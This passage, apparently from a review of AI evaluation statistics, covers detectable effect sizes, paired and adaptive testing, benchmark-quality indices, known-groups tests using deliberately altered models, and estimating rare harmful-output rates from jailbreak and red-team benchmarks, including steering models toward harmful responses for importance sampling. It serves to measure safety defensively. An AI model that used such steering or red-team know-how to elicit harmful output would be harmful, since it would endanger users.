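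Pairing and repetition work well together because they remove different kinds of noise. In the earlier example of a 200-item benchmark, the variance was 0.04 between items and 0.17 within them. The next table shows the MDE for comparing the system in that example with a nearly identical one, for which ω² is close to zero.

| Responses per item | Different items | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 points | 11.5 points |
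| 10 | 6.7 points | 3.7 points |

Pairing alone reduces the MDE by only a tenth, because most of the noise comes from random responses. Once repetition has reduced that noise, pairing nearly halves what remains. A lightly retrained model may share its predecessor's weak spots, so repeated responses are likely to be especially useful for testing safety fixes. They are less useful for comparing unrelated systems with different weak spots.

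Miller's 2024 paper adapted this method of planning an AI evaluation from the literature on experimental design. In its worked example, two models answer 198 questions, each model has a within-item variance of 1/6, and the models' true scores on the questions have a correlation of 0.5. Increasing the number of responses each model gives per question from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

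Those figures contain a small error. The true scores have a variance of 1/12 for each model, so with a correlation of 0.5 their covariance is 1/24 and ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Miller uses 1/9, which would correspond to a correlation of one third. With the correct value, the MDE falls from 12.9% to 6.8%:

| Responses per item (K) | MDE with ω² = 1/12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 10.0 points |
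| 5 | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 6.8 points |
| Unlimited | 5.7 points |

The error affects a recommendation but not the method. Miller used the same 1/9 to calculate that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions when responses have no random variation, and concluded that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Using 1/12 instead gives about 727.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few responses. As with a single score, new questions would help more than repeated responses. One response to each of 1,980 different questions would reduce the MDE to 4.1 points.

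For questions with a one-word answer, an evaluator can remove the response noise without repeating questions by scoring the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the others. The variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated responses can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also change the average score, so the test would no longer measure the system as people use it.

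### Overlapping intervals and the capability check

A common shortcut is to draw a 95% interval around each score and claim a difference only if the intervals don't overlap. This is much stricter than testing the difference directly. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. In an ordinary two-sample test, the random errors partly cancel, so the threshold is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors. The paired test usually has an even lower threshold.

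For scores near 70% on 200 items, the thresholds are:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Intervals do not overlap | 12.7 points |
| Two-sample test | 9.0 points |
| Paired test, d = 0.3 | 7.6 points |
| Paired test, d = 0.1 | 4.4 points |

If two equally good systems answered separate samples, their confidence intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, well below the 5% false positive rate that most researchers accept. Requiring intervals not to overlap is therefore a stricter test, which may suit someone claiming an improvement, but a check for damage would miss more real damage.

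Chen and colleagues' capability check uses this rule, so it misses drops below about 11 to 13 points. A method that caused a true drop of that size would still pass about half the time, and the drop would have to be around 16 points for the check to reject the method with 80% probability. Besides the 200 IFEval prompts, the check covered 200 GSM8K problems and 300 general knowledge questions from MMLU.

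The five methods that passed despite losing at least 9.5 points on IFEval targeted prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination. The method against reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) also passed, although its GSM8K score fell by 10.0 points. If the baseline scores were near 70%, an ordinary two-sample test would have detected all six losses.

Every model answered the same prompts, so the researchers already had the data for a paired test. A loss of 9.5 points on 200 prompts is a net loss of 19 prompts. By McNemar's exact test, that loss is significant if the trained and untrained models disagreed on no more than 83 prompts, or about 42%. Two unrelated models with scores of 70% and 60.5% would disagree on about 46%, and a model and its retrained version should disagree less often than that.

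Changing the test would not be enough, because a non-significant loss doesn't show that a fix did no damage. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state the largest loss they would accept, run a paired test against that margin, and release the result for every item. The fix passes if the lower end of the paired 95% interval for the change is above the negative of the margin. If a fix truly has no effect, the smallest loss that this test can rule out with 80% probability equals the paired MDE. At a disagreement rate of 0.3, that is 10.8 points with 200 prompts, and ruling out a 5-point loss would take about 940 prompts.

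### Choosing items adaptively

An evaluator can save money by leaving out items on which systems always agree, because those items don't help detect a difference between the systems. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large set of knowledge questions, and removed the items whose result never changed. This cut the benchmark by more than 40% but kept 86% and 89% of the changed results in later tests of two compressed versions of the model.

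Adaptive testing goes further by choosing different items for each system. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use item response theory, a method from educational testing, for this purpose. Their model extends the logistic curve used earlier for ceilings:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success, p, rises with ability. An item's information about θ is a²p(1 − p). An item with a discrimination of 2 whose difficulty matches the system's ability provides information of 1. An item with a discrimination of 1 that is three units too hard provides only 0.045, so it would take about 22 such items to provide as much.

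The researchers first estimate a and b for every item from the results of existing models. To test a new model, they start with a rough estimate of its ability, give it the most informative item, update the estimate, and repeat until they reach a set number of items. Calibrated on 102 models, the method gave less erratic MMLU results during a model's training than random sampling did, and better predicted performance on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth of the items. Many items with low discrimination also had wrong labels, so the method can help check benchmark quality.

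In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks. They ranked ten new models on the selected items and on the full benchmark, then measured the rank correlation between the two. Wherever a correlation above 0.90 was attainable, the method reached it with at most a fifth of the items. On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed fewer than ten of the 5,694 items.

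A correlation of 0.90 is a weak standard for telling similar systems apart. Ranking ten models and then swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on would still give a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. Adaptive selection can therefore reproduce the broad order with fewer items without showing whether a small difference is real.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates distinguish models near the ceiling. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These estimates can be useful because they account for which items a model failed as well as how many. But near the ceiling, the ability scale magnifies noise as well as differences between scores. If all 1,000 items had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate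 would be about 0.16 at a score of 0.957 and 1.0 at 0.999. A single unsafe response can therefore shift the estimate considerably near the top.

The savings depend on the assumption that responses to different items are independent given ability, which is doubtful for items from one template. They also depend on the assumptions that a single ability applies to the whole benchmark and that each item's difficulty and discrimination are known and fixed. On two of the six safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues had results from only 29 models and set ten aside for testing, so they estimated both values for each item from 19 responses.

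Safety training can break the last assumption. If it teaches a model to resist role-play attacks but not others, role-play items that were hard for every earlier model become easy for this one. An adaptive test might then choose mostly role-play items and overestimate the improvement, or choose few of them and miss it.

Adaptive selection also prevents a fully paired comparison, because two systems may receive different items. Spagliardi and colleagues tested an alternative in which every system receives the same fixed subset of informative items, which reduced the number of items by 80% to 99.8%. This allows item-by-item comparison, but the subset is unrepresentative by design, so the failure rate on it does not estimate the rate on the full benchmark.

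## Indices that set the gap between systems against noise

The MDE is a property of a test design, so it doesn't show whether the systems people compare differ by that much. Several researchers have proposed indices that compare the differences between systems with the noise, usually by dividing the spread of the systems' scores by a measure of noise. The result depends heavily on which systems and which noise one chooses to include.

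### Early measures of separability

*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used an early measure of this kind. The paper introduced Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts for testing chat models, and defined separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, while the older MT-Bench separated 22.6%. The measure accounts for noise, but its strict overlap rule understates how many pairs a benchmark can tell apart.

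AutoBencher (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a system that uses a language model to write test questions, has a simpler measure called separability, which is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Five models that score 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% have a separability of 6 points, whether they answered 20 questions or 20,000. If five models with a true score of 50% each answered a separate set of 25 questions, noise alone would produce a separability of about 7 points. A developer who selected benchmarks by this measure would tend to favour small ones.

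### The signal-to-noise ratio

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers choose which collection of text to train a large language model on. They first train a small model on each candidate collection and compare the scores, which helps only if large models would rank the collections in the same order. Decision accuracy is the paper's term for the share of pairs of collections that small and large models rank the same way. The study used 25 collections, which form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right.

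They define the signal as the gap between the best and worst models, divided by the average score. The models must have had similar amounts of computation for training. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average score:

signal-to-noise ratio = ( (highest − lowest) / mean ) / ( SD over last checkpoints / mean )

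Comparing checkpoints can replace repeated training as a way to estimate noise, and it takes less compute. The researchers trained ten models with different random starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these models also tended to vary more between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

The full study covers 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code and, according to its abstract, 375 open models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The 63% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers compared about 20 definitions of signal and chose the one that predicted best. However, the ordinary standard deviation of the models' scores did almost as well, so the finding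 does not depend on that choice.

They then tried to raise the ratio. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subtasks with the highest ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full benchmark, and keeping six subtasks of a benchmark generated with AutoBencher improved it by 5 points. One point is three of the 300 pairs, so these gains are modest. Averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 tasks from 68.9% to 71.3%, but on most single tasks the change was less than a point, and it was sometimes negative.

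Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor items. Of 20 MMLU subtasks with label errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were among the 20 subtasks with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subtasks, so chance would produce an overlap of about seven. The observed overlap is weak evidence that a low ratio indicates poor items, and the ratio cannot replace reading them.

Changing the metric had a larger effect. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. On GSM8K, where small models rarely get a full answer right, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. A safety researcher could likewise measure the probability of a harmful response instead of counting harmful responses. That would reveal smaller changes, but a fall in this probability would not necessarily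 mean that the model causes harm less often.

Adding questions helped up to about 1,000, after which some benchmarks gained little. The benchmark made with AutoBencher had more than 30,000 questions but the highest checkpoint noise of all, more than a 300-question sample from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A longer test does not average out this noise, just as it does not average out noise from training seeds.

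Heineman and colleagues set no minimum ratio, and any fixed minimum would be hard to defend. The gap between the best and worst of several models grows with the number of models, even if all of them are equally good. If their scores varied only as much as one model's checkpoints do, the expected ratio would be about 2.8 for eight models and 3.9 for 25. The ratio also changes with the size of the models:

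| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The researchers had at least eight models at each of these sizes. With a minimum of 4, SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, would pass at the smallest size and fail at the two largest. The mathematics benchmark would fail at the smallest size and pass at the others.

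None of the 30 benchmarks tests safety, but a developer choosing among several safety fixes could calculate the same ratio from each fix's score and the scores of the last few checkpoints of one training run. The ratio would indicate whether the fixes differ by more than training noise, but not whether the result would hold on other test items.

### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measures saturation with an index that compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

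R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Equal scores give an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. A gap of 0.6 standard errors gives 0.70, and a gap of 1.96 gives 0.02. The researchers call saturation high from an index of 0.7, very high from 0.9 and very low below 0.01.

They calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, most of which test capabilities, though the set includes TruthfulQA and the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them. A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression with all the recorded properties. Saturation was higher on older benchmarks and lower on those with more items. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

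The evidence for an effect of age is weaker than it appears from the regression. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the simple trend in the index was not statistically significant. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, which makes larger benchmarks appear less saturated even if their scores are no more spread out. If the best system scores 92% and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.91 for a benchmark of 100 items and 0.41 for one of 10,000.

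The study also found no benefit from keeping test items private, and it advises developers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and about half of the 60 were saturated. With those numbers, the saturation rates of the private benchmarks and the other 56 would have to differ by around 70 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so it could have missed a substantial benefit.

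#### How the effective sample size decides the verdict

To calculate the standard error in the index, the researchers use the square root of the number of items, n, instead of the usual n, so 1,000 items count as about 32. They say that the full n would let a few huge benchmarks dominate and give "artificially low saturation estimates for large benchmarks". But if the items are independent, a large benchmark does have a small standard error, and the reason for making a benchmark large is to detect small gaps.

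Suppose the best system scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 88%. With 32 effective items, the standard error of the difference is 7.5 points, R is 0.53 and the index is 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is 3.0 and the index is about 0.0001, which counts as very low saturation.

The next table compares the index with an ordinary test of two systems that score around 90%. Gaps are in percentage points.

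| Items | Smallest significant gap | Largest gap rated highly saturated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

At 100 items the two thresholds nearly agree. On larger benchmarks, the index can report high saturation even though the gap is clearly significant.

Related items reduce the effective sample size, but seldom by this much. The loss was nearly this large for Qiu's templated mathematics problems but would be far smaller for software tasks grouped by repository. An evaluator can estimate the correlation between related items in each benchmark instead of applying the same reduction to all of them.

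The index would still be unreliable with the full n, because it compares the highest and lowest of five scores. If five systems were equally good and had independent errors, their best and worst scores would typically differ by about 1.6 standard errors by chance. The index would then be 0.08, which indicates low saturation. Only about one such group in 40 would reach 0.7. Tukey's range test is fairer because it accounfor the choice of the highest and lowest scores. For five systems, it requires a gap of 3.86 times the standard error of a single score, or about 3.7 points here. The 4-point gap in the example is therefore just significant, which neither version of the index shows.

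When the researchers switched from the square root to the full n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. When they compared the best system with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index may therefore help judge which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a rule to drop every benchmark above 0.7 would depend mainly on an arbitrary exponent.

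The index also leaves out part of the researchers' definition of saturation. They call a benchmark saturated only if the leading systems' scores are both close together and near its ceiling. If the scores are close together but not near the ceiling, they call it stagnated. However, the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot separate the two cases. For example, when the best frontier score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, the index would have been at least 0.96 whatever the fifth system scored, but a later model scored far higher than 0.50%.

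### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, set out to measure the usefulness of a benchmark more broadly. They collected the scores that developers had reported for 117 models on 158 benchmarks and combined three measures, each between 0 and 1:

index = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact

Discrimination combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold with the spread of the middle 80% of scores. Anti-saturation is mainly the distance between the average score and the maximum, with more weight on the scores of capable models. A fifth of it comes from projecting the average score 30 days ahead. Impact depends on how many models have a reported score, again with more weight on capable ones. To avoid circularity, the researchers estimate each model's capability from all the other benchmarks.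 They weight the three measures by how much each varies between benchmarks and how little it overlaps with the others.

Humanity's Last Exam ranked first with an index of 0.685, and GSM8K ranked 140th with 0.220. These results seem reasonable, but the discrimination measure does not test whether differences between models exceed sampling noise. Its threshold is 2% of the range between the highest and lowest scores, regardless of the number of items. On a 100-item benchmark where models score from 40% to 80%, the threshold is 0.8 points, which is less than the value of one item. Any two models with different scores would therefore count as distinguishable, although a difference near the middle of that range must be about 14 points to be statistically significant for independent samples.

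For example, Zhu and colleagues had results for only four models on HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems. All six pairs of models differed by more than the threshold, so HumanEval got the maximum of 1.0 on this part of the index. The spread they report implies a threshold of at most 0.4 points, so even a one-problem difference, worth 0.6 points, would exceed it.

The researchers varied the threshold from 0.5% to 5% of the range and found that the ranking of benchmarks barely changed. This does not show that pairs of systems with gaps above the threshold really differ. They also report that rankings were fairly stable when they added random noise to the scores, but a stable index can still ignore sample size.

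The index is also a poor guide to admitting safety benchmarks because nearly a third of it measures adoption. A new test for an unusual kind of misbehaviour would score badly until developers of capable models began reporting results on it. Zhu and colleagues also exclude any benchmark with results from fewer than three models. The anti-saturation part would lower the score of a test on which most models already behave safely, even if the test was meant to catch the occasional model that does not.

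### The resolution of a leaderboard

A leaderboard's published scores are often enough to estimate its MDE. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, did this for leaderboards of models that predict time series such as electricity use. They calculate the MDE for each pair of neighbouring models in the top ten and call the median the leaderboard's resolution. They then divide the resolution by the median gap between neighbours. A ratio above 1 means the typical gap is too small to detect reliably.

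They count each independent source of data once, however many tests a leaderboard derives from it. GIFT-Eval ranks models on 97 tests drawn from only 28 datasets. With so few sources, the multiplier for the minimum detectable effect (MDE) rises from 2.80 to about 3.0. The resolution is 6.8 rank places, which is 7.5 times the median gap of 0.91. The top ten spans only 11 places. They estimate that resolving the median gap would take about 48 times as many datasets.

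| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Resolution ÷ median gap | Neighbours separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOM, each series as a source | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, each domain as a source | 23 | 2.0 | 5 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| GIFT-Eval | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 |

The two rows for BOOM use the same scores. The leaderboard's ability to tell the typical gap between systems from noise depends on whether series from one domain count as independent, which can't be determined from the number of series alone.

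Sikder and Pillutla also found that adding new models could change the order of existing ones that nobody had retested. GIFT-Eval sorts models by their average rank, so each new entry shifts the ranks of the others. Over 141 updates, this reversed the order of 20 pairs in the top ten. Sorting by a score that depends only on a model's own results would have reversed none. Safety leaderboards that use average ranks or win rates can have the same problem.

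This index has a better foundation than the others because its numerator is an MDE and accounts for related data. Its denominator, the gap between neighbouring systems, is less useful for deciding whether to admit a benchmark. Suppose ten systems have failure rates spread evenly from 5% to 15% on 500 items, so neighbours are 1.1 points apart. If neighbours disagree on 10% of items, the paired MDE is 4.0 points and the ratio is 3.6. The benchmark cannot reliably rank neighbours, but it has a good chance of detecting a fix that lowers a system's failure rate from 15% to 10%. If several developers submitted near-copies of these systems, the gaps would shrink and the ratio would rise sharply, even though the benchmark could still detect the same fix. For testing a fix, the smallest improvement worth having is a better denominator.

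### Known-groups tests

Zhu and colleagues checked their index on benchmarks whose status was already fairly clear. The index averaged 0.225 for seven benchmarks that researchers widely regard as saturated and 0.605 for five in active use. Part of this gap was expected, because continued use in developers' reports helped define the active group and also raises the impact score. Discrimination alone also separated the groups, with saturated benchmarks scoring at most 0.56 and active ones at least 0.66.

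An evaluator can apply what psychologists call a known-groups test to a safety benchmark. The evaluator runs the benchmark on a model built to show the target behaviour (often called a model organism) and on a similar model without it. If the scores do not differ, either the benchmark misses the behaviour or the two models are less different than the evaluator thought.

Anthropic used this design to check Bloom, an open-source tool it released in December 2025. Bloom takes a description of a behaviour and uses language models to invent scenarios, run them on the system under test and judge the transcripts. Anthropic compared ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to show one of ten unusual behaviours, and Bloom separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. People who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as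 often as the altered one, so the fault lay in the choice of groups.

Known-groups tests provide evidence that no leaderboard-based index can, because the evaluator knows in advance which system should look worse. A benchmark that mostly measured reasoning ability could have an excellent signal-to-noise ratio, but it should not separate two versions of one model that differ only in, say, sycophancy. If the altered version also writes more clumsily or refuses more often, however, the benchmark may be detecting those differences instead of sycophancy. A useful control is to run the benchmark on a model altered to show an unrelated behaviour, which should hardly change the score.

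The usual weakness is that the groups are too far apart. Suppose the altered model fails on 80% of items and the ordinary one on 10%. With 25 items each, the difference is seven standard errors, so the benchmark will almost certainly pass. But a developer may need to detect a change from 20% to 10%, which is only one standard error with 25 items each, so the chance of detecting it is roughly one in six.

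An evaluator can make a known-groups test harder without building another model by mixing the two models' responses. Replacing a random seventh of the ordinary model's responses with the altered model's responses to the same items raises the expected failure rate from 10% to 20%. To test directly whether the benchmark can resolve a difference of the size that matters, the evaluator can repeat this with different random replacements and samples of items, and count how often the benchmark detects the difference. With separate samples of 200 items each, it should do so about 80% of the time.

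### When to re-test and when to retire a benchmark

All of these indices depend on the systems compared as well as the benchmark, so their values can change when only the systems do. In the two months after Sikder and Pillutla's main analysis, GIFT-Eval grew from 128 displayed entries to 170, and its ratio rose from 7.5 to 36. Reports of an index value should therefore include the date and a list of the systems, and users should recalculate the value when they compare new systems.

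*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends that developers decide at the design stage when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. It suggests making these changes once the leading systems become statistically indistinguishable, but gives no numerical threshold. One workable rule is to stop using a benchmark for rankings when the gaps between leading systems fall below its minimum detectable effect (MDE). The best response then depends on where the scores lie.

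If the systems cluster near the optimum, the developer can add harder items. Adding items of the same difficulty would also shrink the MDE, but the number needed would rise as the remaining gaps become smaller. If the systems cluster well below the optimum, the developer should first check for faulty items. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, so scores could level off before models had mastered the task. If the items are sound, the benchmark is worth keeping because the next generation of systems may separate on it, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

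A benchmark retired from a leaderboard can still be useful. Small open models, such as those Chen and colleagues trained, can fail often on tests that frontier systems pass. A benchmark on which every current system behaves safely can also reveal unsafe behavior in a new one. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest using saturated benchmarks as basic sanity checks.

Changes to the benchmark also call for a new test. After a developer replaces the judge or updates the software, scores may move closer together, and the developer cannot tell from the leaderboard alone whether the systems or the measurement changed. Rerunning the two models from the known-groups test would help to answer this. If their weights, instructions and settings are the same as before, a gap that shrinks by more than noise would suggest that the measurement changed.

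## Rare failures and judge errors in safety scores

In safety work a near-perfect score may be the goal, so a benchmark that fails a ceiling rule can still provide evidence that the failure rate is below a limit. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of items and the judge's accuracy.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a system with a true failure rate p answers n independent items. The chance that it fails on none of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

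(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With 25 items the exact bound is 11%, so a model with a perfect score on a benchmark of Chen and colleagues' minimum size could still fail about one time in nine. With 300 items the bound is 1%.

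This test rarely passes an unsafe system, but it can easily reject a safe one. A system with a true failure rate of 0.25%, a quarter of a 1% limit, has less than a 50% chance of completing 299 items without a failure. Allowing a few failures makes the test less likely to reject safe systems but requires more items.

| Failures allowed | Items needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a 0.25% rate passes |
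|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 67% |
| 2 | 628 | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | 87% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the test, because starting with 299 items and adding more after each failure gives an unsafe system several chances to pass.

Comparing two low failure rates takes far more data than showing that one rate is low. With separate samples, telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 items per system. It takes nearly 800 even if both systems answer the same items and the safer one fails only where the other also fails. A benchmark of 300 items can support the claim that one system fails less than 1% of the time, but with separate samples it has only about a one in six chance of showing that this system is safer than another with twice its failure rate.

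### How far a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by how much it changes the odds between two hypotheses. Under one, the failure rate has an elevated value, p_u. Under the other, it has an acceptable value, p_s. The odds of elevated risk after n responses without a failure are the previous odds multiplied by

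Λ = ( (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) )^n

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. For evidence of safety, a clean result on the largest benchmark the budget allows sets that ceiling.

For example, AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a run with no failures gives a Λ of 0.073. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the higher one at 7%. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 43%.

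Solving for n gives approximately −ln Λ / (p_u − p_s). The next table shows how many prompts a system must answer without a failure when the acceptable failure rate is half the elevated one.

| Elevated failure rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should use the last column. A benchmark of modest size can meet that standard for failures that occur in about 1% of responses, but not for those that occur once in 10,000. If the benchmark is limited to 100,000 prompts, a result with no failures cannot halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate when that rate is below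 about 1 in 70,000.

These numbers also depend on which failure rate counts as acceptable. If an acceptable system almost never fails, about half as many prompts are enough, but the number still grows tenfold when the failure rate falls tenfold.

Kaur concludes that, with 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result (no failures) carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a single failure. Both results favor the lower rate, because the two rates predict about five failures and two or three, respectively. A clean result on one test therefore adds to the evidence from a single failure on another, rather than canceling it out.

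The formula also applies to testers who adapt their prompts as they go, but a hundred prompts that build on one another count as one attempt. The effect of an unsuccessful attempt depends on how much more often the whole procedure succeeds against an unsafe system than against an acceptable one. If it succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% against an acceptable one, one unsuccessful attempt divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable system, the attempt divides those odds by only 1.5. Estimating these rates requires models known to be unsafe or acceptable, as in a known-groups test.

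All these calculations apply only to the prompts in the test. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. An evaluator who finds no failures on these benchmarks can't set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use without showing how the two are related. The comparison did not cover malicious users, whom the benchmarks may represent better.

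### Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A failure rate per prompt can differ from a failure rate per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the per-prompt failure rate is 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the per-response rate, which is the rate users would encounter.

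Repeated sampling can reveal failures that may not appear in a single response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. A judge flagged Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response as harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model generated 10,000 random responses to each request, the judge flagged at least one response as harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

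Very small judge errors matter at this scale. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false flag in K responses as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the chance of a false flag on each. If f is one in 10,000, the chance is 63% over 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues' judge flagged at least one response to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its false flags must be rarer than one in 10,000 on most of Olmo's responses, though they could be more common on Llama's.

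Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated failure rate = average of ( probability under original / probability under altered ) × harmful

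The last term is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method needs the model's weights, and it treats the judge's verdicts as correct.

The researchers report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no failures 95% of the time. However, they checked the method against estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses per request and left out requests for which those responses contained no failures. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out, and when it stays in, the reference estimate is on average about 1.6 times too high.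 The check therefore provides little evidence of the method's accuracy at lower rates. One published estimate, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could verify by ordinary sampling.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the altered model seldom writes the kind of harmful response the original would write, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that search for rare inputs, which often find none for the rarest events and so estimate zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and spend more of the budget on partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. They identify these from the model's internal representations,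 so their method also needs more than ordinary user access.

A precise estimate of the failure rate on one request may be a poor guide to the rate on another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the request used for the Phi-4 estimate in 25 ways, and the highest estimate among the new versions was 0.15%, hundreds of millions of times the original. The researchers also used such estimates to predict the worst failure rate on requests they had held back, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request were usually in both halves, and predictions for new subjects would be harder.

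Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how the highest failure probability will grow as a model receives more queries. They estimate the failure probability p for each test query, take the ten highest, and assume that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose p is 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third twice more, p is about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

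Forecasts of misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the set-ups tested, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 on a log10 scale), so some forecasts were far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text. In a smaller experiment that counted any useful harmful answer, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

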